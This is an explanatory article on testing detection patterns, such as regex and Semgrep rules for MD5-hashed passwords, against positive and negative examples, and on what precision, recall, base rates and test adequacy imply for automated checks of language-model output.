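# Testing detection patterns on their own positive and negative examples, and what this shows about proxy checks of model output

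## What a detection pattern is and what its examples are for

Language models write far more text and code than people can read. WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT from April 2023 to May 2024, includes 82,843 conversations in which the model wrote code. *WildCode Revisited* (Khanmohammadi, Roy and colleagues, 2025) took 60,451 Python snippets from them, more than most teams could read by hand. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (Commey, 2026) estimates that human review of a thousand outputs takes days and costs $1,000 or more, while an exact text comparison takes a few seconds and costs about a cent. These are rough figures from earlier studies, but the difference in cost is about five orders of magnitude.

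So developers and researchers use a checker, an automated procedure that labels an output flawed or acceptable. The flaw they want to detect, such as insecure code, a wrong answer or dangerous advice, is the target property. A program can seldom observe the flaw directly, so it tests for a proxy, an observable feature that tends to accompany the flaw. A detection pattern is a checker written as an explicit rule. The simplest detection patterns are regular expressions, which describe strings of characters to search for. Khanmohammadi and colleagues ran 648 ready-made security rules over the code they had collected.

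People who write detection patterns often include a few examples. A positive example is a known-bad sample that the pattern must flag, and a negative example is a known-good sample that it must not flag. Running the pattern on these examples is called the self-test.

### A rule for MD5 passwords

A website has to recognise a user's password at login, but it should not store the password itself, because someone may steal the database. Websites usually store a hash instead, which is a fixed-length string computed from the password by a function that nobody can simply run backwards. A thief can still hash likely passwords one after another and compare the results with the stolen strings, so the users' safety depends on how much computation each guess takes.

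According to the documentation for *hashlib*, Python's standard hashing library, a good password hash is tunable, slow and salted. A salt is a random value hashed along with the password, so that two users with the same password end up with different hashes. PyNaCl's *Password hashing* describes the schemes in use as repeating a hash function many times over the password and salt, and newer ones such as scrypt and argon2id also use a lot of memory. An article from USENIX puts the guessing rate against DES-crypt, an old password scheme, at 6.3 billion passwords a second, up from 45 a second 34 years earlier. Against bcrypt, a deliberately slow scheme, a high-end graphics card can guess only about 184,000 a second, even at a low work factor.

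MD5 is a general-purpose hash function from the early 1990s, and it is fast, which makes it a bad choice for passwords. Suppose, then, that someone wants to find Python code that protects passwords with MD5, and writes a rule that searches for the text `hashlib.md5(`. The positive example is a password hashed in just this way:

```python
stored = hashlib.md5(password.encode()).hexdigest()
```

The negative example stores the password with scrypt:

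```python
salt = os.urandom(16)
stored = salt + hashlib.scrypt(password.encode(), salt=salt, n=16384, r=8, p=1)
```

The search text occurs in the first sample but not in the second, so the rule passes its self-test. The negative example also calls `hashlib` on a password, so a looser rule that searched for `hashlib.` alone would flag it and fail. If the negative example had only printed the numbers from one to ten, almost any rule would have passed.

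Rules of this kind are in everyday use. The code-scanning tool Semgrep has a public registry of them. One, *md5-used-as-password*, comes with three samples that it must flag and four that it must not flag. It does more than search text, since it follows a value from an MD5 call to any function with "password" in its name. A broader rule in the registry, *insecure-hash-algorithm-md5*, matches any call to `hashlib.md5` unless the programmer has marked the call as unrelated to security.

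### Four outcomes and four rates

If we know whether an output is flawed, we can sort a checker's result into one of four categories. Flagging a flawed output is a correct flag, and failing to flag it is a miss, or false negative. Flagging an acceptable output is a false alarm, or false positive, and leaving it unflagged is a correct silence.

Suppose that a model has written 10,000 snippets and that 200 of them store passwords in a way that a thief could easily undo. Of these 200, 60 contain `hashlib.md5(`. Another 20 use MD5 but call it in some other way. The remaining 120 keep the password in plain text or use another fast hash. Thirty harmless snippets also contain the search text, because they use MD5 to check whether a file has changed. The numbers are invented, but they make the definitions concrete:

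| | Flawed | Acceptable | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Flagged | 60 (correct flags) | 30 (false alarms) | 90 |
| Not flagged | 140 (misses) | 9,770 (correct silences) | 9,910 |
| Total | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

Recall, also called sensitivity, is the share of flawed outputs that the checker flags, here 60 out of 200, or 30%. Specificity is the share of acceptable outputs that it does not flag, here 9,770 out of 9,800, or 99.7%. Precision is the share of flagged outputs that are flawed, here 60 out of 90, or 67%. Prevalence is the share of all outputs that are flawed, here 2%.

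A specificity of 99.7% sounds close to perfect, and yet a third of the flags are wrong. The reason is that acceptable snippets outnumber flawed ones by 49 to 1, so even a tiny rate of error among them produces a noticeable pile of false alarms. With recall *r*, specificity *s* and prevalence *p*, the relation is

precision = *rp* / (*rp* + (1 − *s*)(1 − *p*)).

If prevalence falls from 2% to 0.2% while recall and specificity stay the same, the same rule's precision drops from 67% to about 16%. A team that takes over a checker from someone else therefore cannot assume it will have the same precision unless the flaw is about equally common in both places.

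In the self-test, the MD5 rule matches the one positive example and doesn't match the one negative example, so its recall and specificity are both one out of one. Prevalence is 50% because the author wrote one example of each kind.

### Verification and validation

The MD5 rule can be wrong in two ways, and a passed self-test can hide the difference between them. The rule may not do what its author intended, which is a failure of verification, or it may be intended to match something that doesn't correspond to the flaw, which is a failure of validation.

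The first issue is verification. The author meant to detect MD5 protecting a password, but the rule detects the text `hashlib.md5(`. It therefore misses a programmer who writes `from hashlib import md5` and then calls `md5(password.encode())`, which the author meant to catch. It also flags file checksums that use `hashlib.md5(`, which the author didn't want to catch, and ordinary prose, such as a model's advice never to use `hashlib.md5()` for passwords. To avoid such false alarms, the pipeline in *CIPHER* (2026), a study of cryptographic flaws in model-written code, extracts the code from each answer before analysis, but it treats the whole answer as code when the extraction fails.

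Khanmohammadi and colleagues report that, in the ChatGPT conversations, Semgrep's broad MD5 rule fired in 33 Python files and the password rule in 2. The other 31 files are not necessarily false alarms for someone looking for passwords. The password rule depends on a function name, so it may well miss code that hashes a password with MD5 and puts the result in a variable called `stored`. More than 2 files could therefore contain MD5 passwords, but the two counts alone are not enough to tell.

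Some authors narrow the question by writing down what their rule leaves out. Astral's *hashlib insecure hash function*, which documents a similar rule in the Ruff code checker, lists the algorithm names that the rule targets and adds that it does not attempt to cover platform-specific aliases such as "ssl3-md5". When the rule skips code that uses such an alias, verification has not failed, because the rule behaves as its author intended, but anyone looking for weak hashes still misses one.

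Verification usually relies on samples too. *How Far Can LLMs Go in Generating Android Lint Checks* (2026) studies language models that write static-analysis rules for Android apps. It counts a rule as correct if it passes the original developers' test suite, reasoning that those tests encode the intended behaviour, but acknowledges that such a rule could still misbehave on unseen code.

Improving the pattern, however, cannot help with validation. In the invented batch of 10,000 snippets, 80 use MD5 on a password. The rule finds 60 of them, so its recall is 75% measured against its author's intention and 30% measured against the flaw. A perfect version would find all 80 and stop flagging the 30 checksums. Precision would rise to 100%, but recall against the flaw would reach only 40%, because the other 120 flawed snippets contain no MD5.

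Real output can be less kind than the invented batch. Morkonda, Selim and Assal (2026), in *Security of LLM-generated Code*, collected 567 Python snippets from seven coding tools of the GPT-4o and Claude 3 generation and counted 210 cases of insufficiently protected credentials. Most involved passwords in plain text. Many of the tools used SHA-256, a newer hash that is sound for other purposes but too fast for this one. None of the snippets used MD5. A flawless MD5 rule would have flagged nothing, and its recall on those 210 cases would have been zero. (GPT-4o did the labelling for this category, so the count of 210 has its own margin of error, but that hardly rescues the rule.)

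An empty report from a rule that detects MD5 does not show that passwords are safe, though people read it that way in practice. The rule is not at fault for missing plain-text passwords, because it was only meant to find MD5, and a sensible team runs many rules side by side. The misreading is easiest to make after a repair. Rashidi (2026), in *Open-Source Intelligence for Code Provenance*, gave language models short programs with known vulnerabilities and asked for corrected versions. Each program came with one regular expression for the insecure pattern and another for the proper defence. In 16% of 131 repairs, the insecure pattern was gone but the expected defence had not appeared. In Rashidi's example, a repair deletes the MD5 call and stores the password in plain text. The code is now worse, but a scanner that searches only for the insecure pattern would pass it as clean. The 16% may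 be somewhat too high, because a model could have chosen a sound defence that the second expression did not list. Rashidi names the reliance on text patterns as the main threat to the study's construct validity, which is the degree to which a measure tracks the property it is said to measure.

A rule's examples reflect its author's view of the flaw. One of the four known-good samples for Semgrep's password rule hashes a password with plain SHA-256 and stores the result. The label is correct for testing the rule, since the sample contains no MD5 and the rule should not fire, but the code is not secure, and the rule's own warning text recommends scrypt. *Usage of weak hashing library on a password (MD5)*, Bearer's page for a competing rule, even offers SHA-256 as the remedy. Its stated reason for avoiding MD5 is that two inputs can produce the same hash. If its author had started from how quickly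 an attacker can guess passwords, SHA-256 would have failed too. A rule can therefore pass on every example even when the examples separate good code from bad incorrectly.

### Other sorts of checker

Text patterns are the simplest case. They search the characters of an output. A static-analysis rule examines the structure of a program without running it, and can trace a value from one line to another. A test suite runs the program on chosen inputs and compares the results with the expected ones. A trained classifier, which is a statistical model fitted to labelled samples, assigns each new sample to one of two classes. A language model acting as judge receives the output with written instructions and returns a verdict.

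A test suite for a login page might check that the right password gets a user in and the wrong one does not. Code that stores passwords as MD5 hashes would pass both tests, even though MD5 is not a secure way to store passwords.

Khanmohammadi and colleagues trained a classifier on artificial strings to distinguish real API keys and other secrets in the conversations from placeholders such as "insert_your_key". It made 44 errors on 15,000 further artificial strings. They then applied it to 1,380 conversations that a text search had picked out, and it classified 209 as containing real secrets. Manual inspection confirmed 111 of those, a precision of 53%. The lower prevalence of real secrets explains little of the drop in precision. The classifier had mistaken 18 of 7,500 artificial placeholders for real keys, and at that rate about 1,270 conversations with one placeholder each would yield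 about three false alarms, but there were 98. Conversations with several candidate strings would raise the expected number, though probably not thirtyfold. More likely, the real placeholders did not look much like the artificial ones.

A model used as a judge avoids the narrowness of a search string. Morkonda and colleagues turned to GPT-4o because CodeQL, a static-analysis tool, had found no instances of six of the weaknesses on their list. But a model judge also has to be tested. *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (2025) describes a model-based checker for finding faulty test prompts, whose developers refined its instructions over 900 cases containing deliberate errors. It caught 898 of them. The developers wanted high recall and accepted more false alarms to get it, which is reasonable when discarding a good prompt does little harm. But because all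 900 cases were faulty, a checker that flagged every prompt would have caught them all, so the result doesn't measure specificity.

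## How a self-test is built and run

A self-test needs at least one positive and one negative example, because a rule that flags everything passes any test with only positive examples, and a rule that flags nothing passes any test with only negative ones. Semgrep's public registry requires contributors to supply at least one sample that the rule flags and at least one that it does not. ESLint, a code checker for JavaScript, sets no such minimum, but its *Contribute to Core Rules* requires unit tests for any rule accepted into the main package.

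### What the author supplies and what the tool runs

To test a Semgrep rule, its author writes a file of ordinary source code and puts a comment directly above each line to be checked. The comment `ruleid`, followed by the rule's name, marks a line the rule must flag, and `ok` marks a line it must not flag. The command `semgrep --test` finds the test file by its name, runs the rule on it and compares the findings with the comments. The test fails if a `ruleid` line has no finding or an `ok` line has one.

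Semgrep's *Test rules* also defines two comments for known errors. An author writes `todoruleid` above a line that the rule should flag but doesn't yet, and `todook` above a line that it flags but shouldn't. Neither comment can make the test fail. The manual illustrates all four comments with a rule against Python's `eval`, which executes text as code. The rule misses a call that uses another name for `eval`, and it flags a call whose input is safe. Semgrep prints "All tests passed" even though the rule is wrong on two of the four annotated lines.

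These comments are useful because an author who could not record a known error might delete the sample. But someone who reads only the summary line will not learn about the error. The security firm Trail of Bits forbids both comments in its instructions for writing Semgrep rules.

In ESLint, a rule's author passes two lists, `valid` and `invalid`, to RuleTester. A valid case can be a bare string of code. An invalid case must also include the expected errors, either as a count or as a list that can give the message, line and column of each one. RuleTester runs the rule on every case and throws an error if the result differs from the expected one.

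Test authors specify the expected errors because a rule can flag a bad sample for the wrong reason. Suppose a sample imports a library on line 1 and hashes a password with MD5 on line 3. A faulty rule that flags the import produces one error, so it passes if the author specifies only the number of errors, but fails if the author also specifies that the error should be on line 3. The `requireLocation` option makes the location compulsory for every invalid case.

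The tool ast-grep, which searches code by its structure, uses the same two lists. ast-grep's *Test Your Rule* calls a correct flag Reported, a miss Missing, a false alarm Noisy and a correct silence Validated. The tool prints a dot for each passing case, an M for each miss and an N for each false alarm, followed by the code in question. The manual's example is a rule against `await` inside loops, which makes a program wait for each step to finish before starting the next. To show a failure, the manual leaves the rule unchanged and swaps the labels of two samples, so that a harmless loop counts as Missing and a loop with `await` counts as Noisy. The output would have looked the same if the labels had been right and the rule wrong. A self-test compares a rule with its author's labels, so when they disagree, someone has to decide which to change.

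ast-grep can also save a snapshot of a rule's output, including the message and the highlighted code. Later runs must match the snapshot, and ast-grep's source code has a fifth status, Wrong, for a bad sample that the rule flags with different output. An ESLint author writes the expected line number by hand, but the first ast-grep snapshot comes from the rule itself, so an author who accepts it without reading it may preserve a mistake.

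### One cycle with the MD5 rule

The MD5 rule searches for the text `hashlib.md5(`, and it passed with one MD5 sample and one scrypt sample. Suppose that its author now adds two positive examples and two negative ones:

```python
# must flag
from hashlib import md5
stored = md5(pw).hexdigest()

# must flag
stored = hashlib.new('md5', pw).hexdigest()

# must not flag: the next line is only a comment
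# Never protect a password with hashlib.md5()

# must not flag
file_checksum = hashlib.md5(file_bytes).hexdigest()
```

All four fail: the rule misses both of the new positive examples and flags both of the negative ones.

The obvious response is to change the pattern. A wider regular expression would match any call to a function named `md5`, as well as `hashlib.new` with "md5" as its first argument:

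```text
\bmd5\(|hashlib\.new\(['"]md5['"]
```

This finds both of the missed samples, but the false alarms remain, because the comment and the checksum contain `md5(` too. To get rid of the comment, the author has to stop searching text. Semgrep parses the program first, so a comment cannot match a pattern for a function call. An author can also refer to a function by its full name, as Semgrep's guide to patterns explains, and the pattern `hashlib.md5(...)` then covers `md5(pw)` after the import. The new rule needs two patterns:

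```yaml
pattern-either:
- pattern: hashlib.md5(...)
- pattern: hashlib.new("md5", ...)
```

| Sample | Search for `hashlib.md5(` | Wider text search | Semgrep rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Password with `hashlib.md5` | correct | correct | correct |
| Password with scrypt | correct | correct | correct |
| Password with imported `md5` | miss | correct | correct |
| Password with `hashlib.new` | miss | correct | correct |
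| Comment | false alarm | false alarm | correct |
| File checksum | false alarm | false alarm | false alarm |

The checksum is harder to exclude because it uses the same call as the password sample, only for a different purpose. The author could require the MD5 value to reach a function with "password" in its name, as Semgrep's password rule does. The rule would then stop flagging the checksum, but it would again miss the samples that store `md5(pw)` and `hashlib.new('md5', pw)`, because neither contains such a function.

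Another response is to narrow the rule's description. Python lets a programmer write `usedforsecurity=False` in the call to show that the hash has no security purpose. The author can describe the rule as one that finds MD5 calls without this mark, and leave a person to check whether a password is involved. The unmarked checksum then becomes a positive example, and a marked copy of it becomes the negative one. Semgrep's broad MD5 rule works this way, and its test file includes one call with `usedforsecurity=True`, which the rule must flag, and one with `usedforsecurity=False`, which it must not. Bandit's *B324*, a similar check in a security scanner for Python, also looks for the mark, and it covers `hashlib.new` too.

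The warning users see has to change along with the label. If the author relabels the checksum but the warning still refers to an insecure password, the suite will pass and users will get the same false alarm.

Rule authors can also decide not to handle a rare case. The ESLint maintainers consider a rule complete once it catches at least 80% of the expected violations and covers most of the common exceptions. After that, they add options only in special cases and expect users to silence the remaining false alarms with comments in their code. This policy is reasonable for a style checker, where a missed violation does little harm. 80% might be too low for a rule that protects passwords, and the figure means little unless someone has counted the violations.

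Sometimes a self-test fails because an example is wrong. Suppose the author later extends the rule to all fast hashes, including SHA-256. It would then match the SHA-256 samples that Semgrep's test file labels as good, and the test would fail even though the rule had improved. The author should then correct the examples, for instance by replacing SHA-256 with scrypt.

### Choosing examples

An example is useful if some plausible but wrong rule would fail on it. The test file for Semgrep's password rule contains three pairs of functions that hash a text and pass the result to `user.setPassword`. The functions in each pair are nearly identical, but one uses MD5 and the other uses SHA-256. Two samples that differ only in the feature of interest are called a minimal pair. A rule that fired on every call to `setPassword` would flag both functions and fail the test.

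However, a rule that flagged every use of MD5 would pass on all six functions. The seventh function in the file computes an MD5 hash and passes it to `user.updateSomethingElse`. This is a near-miss negative, an acceptable sample that is almost identical to the flawed ones. It is the only sample in the file on which a rule against MD5-hashed passwords and a rule against all uses of MD5 would give different results.

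The positive examples in the same file are less thorough. The rule lists five ways to create an MD5 hash, but the examples use only three. None uses `hashlib.new`, for which the rule's pattern specifies the named argument `name="MD5"`, in capitals, so the pattern would probably miss `hashlib.new('md5', pw)`. One more positive example would have shown whether it does. It seems sensible to have at least one positive example for every alternative in a rule.

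If a flaw can vary in severity, the examples should cover that range. A buffer overflow occurs when a program reads or writes memory beyond the buffer, the space reserved for a piece of data. *Improving Software Assurance through Static Analysis Tool Expositions* describes a set of 291 small C programs that Kratkiewicz and Lippmann wrote to evaluate tools for finding such overflows. Each program has a corrected version and three flawed ones, which go just past, moderately past, and very far past the end of the buffer. If the set included only the largest overflows, a tool that misses the smaller ones would still pass.

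All of these samples are artificial. Merced's *Source Code Analysis Tool Evaluation* explains why the US National Security Agency's Center for Assured Software preferred artificial samples when it evaluated static-analysis tools. In real code, it is hard to decide whether each finding is correct and to identify the errors that no tool has found. Real programs that contain a broad enough range of constructs are also hard to find.

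Artificial samples contain only what their author thought of, but bug reports can supply cases the author missed. A user reported in GitLab's *Semgrep rules can't detect certain types of Python imports* that Semgrep missed modules loaded with the unusual form `os = __import__("os")`, although Bandit caught them. Another user, on GitHub, found that the pattern `os.system(...)` failed to match when the code imported `os` under a name the program had already used for something else, which few authors would think to test. Someone writing the MD5 rule who read these reports could add a sample with `hashlib = __import__("hashlib")` to see whether the rule matches it.

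A real incident that someone has fixed also provides a minimal pair, because the code had the flaw before the fix and should not have it afterwards. Some researchers generate whole checkers from such fixes. The rule's author still has to make sure that the fix changed nothing else, or the rule may pass its self-test by reacting to an unrelated edit.

### Keeping old examples

After the author repairs an error, the sample that revealed it should stay in the suite as a regression test, which shows whether an old error has come back. In the MD5 example, the author tried to stop the rule from flagging the checksum by requiring a function with "password" in its name, and two earlier misses returned. The author would have noticed this only because those samples were still in the suite.

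Errors can also return in an unchanged rule, because its results depend on the program that runs it. Semgrep's *Testing autofix behavior of SAST rules* recommends annotated samples partly so that rule writers can check their rules after each new release of Semgrep. GitLab's draft *Show that the rule tests fail for semgrep 1.75* records rule tests that passed with version 1.74 of Semgrep and failed with version 1.75. Such a failure does not show which version is right, because the newer one might have corrected a mistake that the old labels marked as correct. But it does prompt someone to investigate before the team relies on the new version.

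A regression test protects only the exact case it contains. Keeping the `md5(pw)` sample does not ensure that the rule will still work if the programmer imports `md5` under another name. One way to test for that is to rewrite code without changing its meaning. Old samples are worth keeping mainly because running them uses almost no resources.

### Scoring pairs together

Minimal pairs also allow stricter scoring. The best-known large collection of these pairs is the Juliet test suite, which the Center for Assured Software created and the US standards institute NIST distributes. According to NIST, Juliet 1.0 has about 60,000 artificial cases covering 177 types of weakness, and a later version for the language C# has almost 29,000 covering 105 types. Merced explains that each case contains a flaw and one or more safe ways of doing the same thing.

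The discrimination rate is the share of pairs in which a tool flags the flawed version and does not flag the corrected one. An evaluator could instead score the versions separately, computing recall on the flawed ones and specificity on the corrected ones.

A rule that flags everything has a recall of 100% but a discrimination rate of zero, because it also flags every corrected version. A rule that tosses a fair coin for each sample has a one-half chance of flagging the flawed version and a one-half chance of leaving the corrected version alone, so on average it gets credit for one pair in four. A biased coin that flags each sample with probability *q* does worse, because its expected score is *q*(1 − *q*), which is highest at *q* = 1/2. If a case has two safe versions and the tool must leave both alone, the fair coin's expected score drops to one in eight.

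One in four is therefore a poor score for a rule that flags half of all samples, but not necessarily for a cautious one. Take 100 invented pairs and a narrow rule that recognises 25 of the flaws and never fires on anything else:

| Checker | Flags only the flawed version | Flags both | Flags neither | Flags only the corrected version |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Flags everything | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
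| Coin toss, on average | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| Narrow rule | 25 | 0 | 75 | 0 |

The coin and the narrow rule have the same discrimination rate of 25%, although the coin knows nothing about the code. What separates them is the last column, the pairs that the checker gets backwards. Write *d* for the discrimination rate and *b* for the share of backward pairs. Recall is *d* plus the share of pairs in which the checker flags both versions, and the false-alarm rate on corrected versions, which is one minus specificity, is *b* plus that same share. Subtracting gives

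*d* − *b* = recall − (1 − specificity).

This difference is zero for the coin and 25 percentage points for the narrow rule. Reporting only the discrimination rate leaves out the backward pairs, so it would be better to report both.

The Center for Assured Software ran nine tools on the roughly 60,000 cases of Juliet 1.0. *Evaluating Bug Finders* (2015) reports that the tools differed significantly in precision and recall, and that their ranking changed from one type of weakness to another. The tool with the best overall score may therefore not be the best at finding badly stored passwords, so a team looking for those should check the scores for that weakness.

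## What a passed self-test allows one to infer

A passed self-test shows only that the rule's results match its author's labels for the samples in the suite. Those labels may be wrong, as in Semgrep's test file, which labels SHA-256 passwords as good. A failed self-test shows a problem with the pattern, a sample's label or the rule's stated scope.

The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra pointed out in 1972 that testing can show that a program has bugs, but not that it has none. *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* notes that he allowed an exception for functions with a finite set of inputs, because a tester can try them all. This exception seldom applies to detection patterns. Someone could test a rule on every algorithm name that Python's `hashlib` accepts, but not on every program that might contain one of those names.

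### Rules that agree on every example

Suppose that the suite for the MD5 rule contains these four examples:

```python
# must flag
stored = hashlib.md5(password.encode()).hexdigest()

# must flag
stored = hashlib.md5(salt + pw).hexdigest()

# must not flag
stored = salt + hashlib.scrypt(pw, salt=salt, n=16384, r=8, p=1)

# must not flag
file_checksum = hashlib.sha256(file_bytes).hexdigest()
```

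The following three regular expressions all pass. Pattern A matches the call, B matches the letters "md5" anywhere, and C matches a line that assigns a hexadecimal hash to a variable called `stored`.

```text
A:  hashlib\.md5\(
B:  md5
C:  stored = .*hexdigest
```

Now add a fifth sample, in which the programmer has imported `md5` by name and writes `stored = md5(pw).hexdigest()`. A misses it, while B and C flag it. Other samples divide the patterns differently:

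| New sample | Flawed? | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Password with imported `md5`, in `stored` | yes | silent | flags | flags |
| Password with plain SHA-256, in `stored` | yes | silent | silent | flags |
| File checksum with `hashlib.md5`, in `file_checksum` | no | flags | flags | silent |
| Password with `hashlib.md5`, in `digest` | yes | flags | flags | silent |

C classifies the first three correctly, although hardly anyone looking for MD5 would have written it. It then misses an ordinary MD5 password because the variable has a different name. All three patterns scored perfectly on the four original examples, so nobody could have predicted these results from those scores.

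Machine-learning courses teach the same problem with coloured shapes. In *Classification (Categorization)*, a set of slides from the University of Texas, the positive examples are a small red circle and a large red circle, and the negative examples are a small red triangle and a large blue circle. The rule "red and a circle" fits all four. A rule that accepts only the two positive examples also fits, as does one that accepts everything except the two negative examples. The last rule accepts a small blue circle, which the other two reject.

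If there are *N* possible samples and the author has labelled *k* of them, then 2^(*N* − *k*) rules for dividing the samples into flagged and unflagged agree with every label. For example, two sizes, two colours and two shapes give eight possible objects, so four labelled examples leave 16 rules. Exactly half of the remaining rules flag any given unlabelled object, because each rule that flags it can be paired with one that differs only on that object. Vidal concludes in *Unbiased Learner* that a program that learns from examples cannot generalise beyond those it has seen if it may choose any rule.

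This argument treats all rules as equally plausible, but rule authors don't choose at random. They know some Python, and they prefer patterns related to the flaw. The reason to trust a rule on new code is then mostly its author's knowledge, which a reviewer can assess by reading the pattern. Anyone who reads pattern C will see that it depends on a variable name. This is an advantage of explicit rules over trained classifiers, where a reviewer has little to read and must rely more on test results.

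### What a random sample would show

Test results can say something about new output if the samples are random. Suppose that someone draws *n* acceptable outputs at random from those a model really produces, and that the checker flags none of them. If its false-alarm rate is *f*, the probability of such a clean run is (1 − *f*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this probability falls to 5%:

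*f* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

The bound is close to 3/*n* when *n* is large, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommended it in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995) to surgeons who read that an operation has had no complications so far. They credited it to the statistician Hanley and restricted it to samples of more than 30.

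| Random negative samples, none flagged | Exact 95% upper bound on the false-alarm rate | 3/*n* |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 95% | not meaningful |
| 4 | 53% | 75% |
| 20 | 14% | 15% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 0.10% |

Semgrep's password rule has four known-good samples. Even if these were a random sample, the rule could flag none of them and still flag half of all acceptable code. The same formula applies to misses. If a checker flags all of 20 randomly drawn flawed outputs, its recall could still be as low as 86%.

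The 95% describes how often the method works. If the true rate were above the bound, fewer than one random sample in twenty would come out clean. The true rate may still be far below the bound, so using the bound as a cautious estimate can lead to bad decisions. In the invented batch of 10,000 snippets, the first MD5 rule had a false-alarm rate of 0.3%. A team that had seen only 20 clean negatives and planned for a rate of 14% would expect about 1,360 false alarms instead of 30, and might discard a useful rule.

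*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) warns against this kind of caution and recommends starting from what one already knows about the rate. This starting assumption, or prior, affects the estimate a good deal when the sample is small. After 20 clean samples, a prior that treats all rates as equally likely gives an expected rate of 4.5%, while Jeffreys' prior, another standard choice for someone who claims to know nothing, gives 2.4%. *Estimating the probability of failure when testing reveals no failures* (Miller, Morell and colleagues, 1992) gives formulas that combine such priors with the results of random software tests.

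### Hand-picked examples and tuned patterns

Self-test examples are almost never a random sample, so they don't support even the bound of 53%. According to O'Reilly's *Case Summary*, from a statistics textbook, the rule of three requires independent trials with the same probability in each. An author who makes up four negative examples meets neither condition, because the examples may all be variations on one idea, and they come from the author's imagination instead of the model's output.

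Hamlet (1985), in *Release Testing for Probable Correctness*, applied the same arithmetic to software. If a program passes 45 tests, a tester can be 90% confident that it fails on at most 5% of inputs, but only if the tests follow the pattern of real use. Hamlet also complained that this number of tests takes no account of the program's size and seemed much too low. To show the effect of biased selection, he imagined someone using a magnet to draw balls from an urn of polished brass and steel, then concluding that all the balls are silver-coloured.

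The person writing a self-test may choose examples that are far easier than typical code, such as a sample that prints the numbers from one to ten, or far harder, such as a near-miss negative. Hamlet and Taylor (1990), in *Partition Testing Does Not Inspire Confidence*, distinguish tests that look for failures from tests that establish confidence. Peculiar inputs are good for finding failures but don't represent daily use, and representative inputs may seldom cause a failure.

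In the invented batch, 30 of the 9,800 acceptable snippets use MD5 for a file checksum and trigger a false alarm. A random sample of 20 acceptable snippets has about a 6% chance of including one of these, and a sample of 300 has about a 60% chance. An author who knows that MD5 is also used for checksums can write such an example at once. The hand-picked example is much better than a random sample at exposing the problem, but it doesn't show how common the problem is.

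When an author changes a rule until it passes its self-test, the pass shows that the rule fits the samples used to tune it. It gives almost no information about the rule's error rate on other code, because the tuning would have ended in a pass whatever that rate was.

This can happen even with random examples. A pattern with a false-alarm rate of 15%, just above the bound for 20 clean samples, would pass 20 random negatives only 4% of the time. But if an author tries 20 such patterns and their errors are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 55%. If the author keeps one that passes, anyone who applies the formula to it will wrongly conclude that its rate is below 14%. Real candidates are usually revisions of each other, so their errors would overlap and the chance would be lower, but the bias would be in the same direction.

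Hamlet describes an extreme case in which a programmer who knows the tests adjusts a program to pass them while leaving it incorrect. Tests can also lose their value without any dishonesty. Hamlet and Taylor point out that once a programmer has corrected all the faults of the kind certain tests were designed to find, there is no reason to believe that those tests have any further significance. The old examples can still catch an old error if it returns, but estimating the error rate requires held-out material, which no longer counts as held out once the author uses it to revise the rule.

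### Why most flags can be wrong

Knowing a checker's exact recall and specificity would not be enough to determine how many of its flags on real output are right, because flaws are far more common in self-tests than in real output. On 100 positive and 100 negative examples, a checker with 95% recall and 95% specificity would label 190 of the 200 correctly, and 95 of its 100 flags would be right. With only five random examples of each kind, the same checker would make no errors about 60% of the time.

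If the checker runs on 10,000 outputs, of which 2% are flawed, it flags 190 of the 200 flawed outputs and 490 of the 9,800 acceptable ones. Only 190 of the 680 flags are right, a precision of 28%. A dashboard that showed the share of flagged outputs would read 6.8%, more than three times the true flaw rate, unless someone corrected for the checker's errors. Overall accuracy is also misleading, because it is still 95%, and a checker that never flagged anything would score 98%.

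Engineers who build intrusion detectors, which watch computer networks for attacks, know this problem well. *Intrusion Detection*, another set of slides from the University of Texas, gives an example in which about 92% of alarms are false. It adds that frequent false alarms can lead people to ignore the system or switch it off. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson argues that, under reasonable assumptions, the false-alarm rate is the limiting factor in a detector's performance.

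The 95% checker supports Axelsson's point. Raising its recall to 100% would increase precision only from 28% to 29%, while raising its specificity to 99% instead would increase precision to 66%. A team can establish a specificity of roughly 99% by testing 300 random negatives with no false alarms. To be confident of 90% precision at this prevalence and recall, the team would need about 1,400 random negatives with no false alarms, far more than most self-tests include.

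Even with a precision of 28%, the checker is useful if a person reviews every flag. The reviewer reads 680 outputs instead of all 10,000 and will find 190 of the 200 flaws, and only about 0.1% of the 9,320 unflagged outputs are flawed. The checker is poorly suited to software that automatically deletes or rewrites whatever is flagged, because almost three-quarters of the changes would be to acceptable output.

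### When test data can prove a checker correct

A pass can sometimes prove correctness as well as support an estimate. In *Toward a theory of test data selection* (1975), Goodenough and Gerhart proved that properly structured tests can demonstrate the absence of errors in a program. Their theorem is about the criterion a tester uses to select a set of tests. In *A Contribution to the Theory of Program Testing* (1985), Bougé restates their definitions in formal logic, and they carry over easily to a checker. A selection criterion is reliable if the checker passes either all the suites that satisfy it or none of them. It is valid if, whenever the checker is wrong about some output, at least one suite that satisfies the criterion exposes an error.

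A criterion that is both reliable and valid is called ideal. If a checker passes one suite that an ideal criterion permits, it is correct on every output. To see why, suppose the checker passed that suite but was wrong about some output. By validity, it would fail some permitted suite. By reliability, it would then fail every permitted suite, including the one it passed, which is a contradiction.

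The Semgrep registry requires at least one positive and one negative example. For the first MD5 rule, this criterion is valid because an author may include any sample, including one that the rule gets wrong. It is not reliable, because the rule passes when the positive example is `hashlib.md5(password.encode())` and fails when it is the imported `md5`. Permitting only the original two examples would make the criterion reliable, since there would be only one suite and therefore only one result. But the criterion would no longer be valid, because the rule would pass that suite and still miss the imported `md5`.

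Zhu, Hall and May, in *Software Unit Test Coverage and Adequacy*, report Weyuker and Ostrand's 1980 finding that, for any given program, a criterion is always valid, reliable or both. If it is not valid, the program has an error that no permitted suite exposes, so the program passes them all, and that makes the criterion reliable. Whether a criterion has both properties therefore depends on which errors the program contains, which is what the tester wanted to find out. Zhu and colleagues also cite Howden's 1976 result that no computable criterion satisfies both requirements. They write that researchers then turned from ideal criteria to practical approximations.

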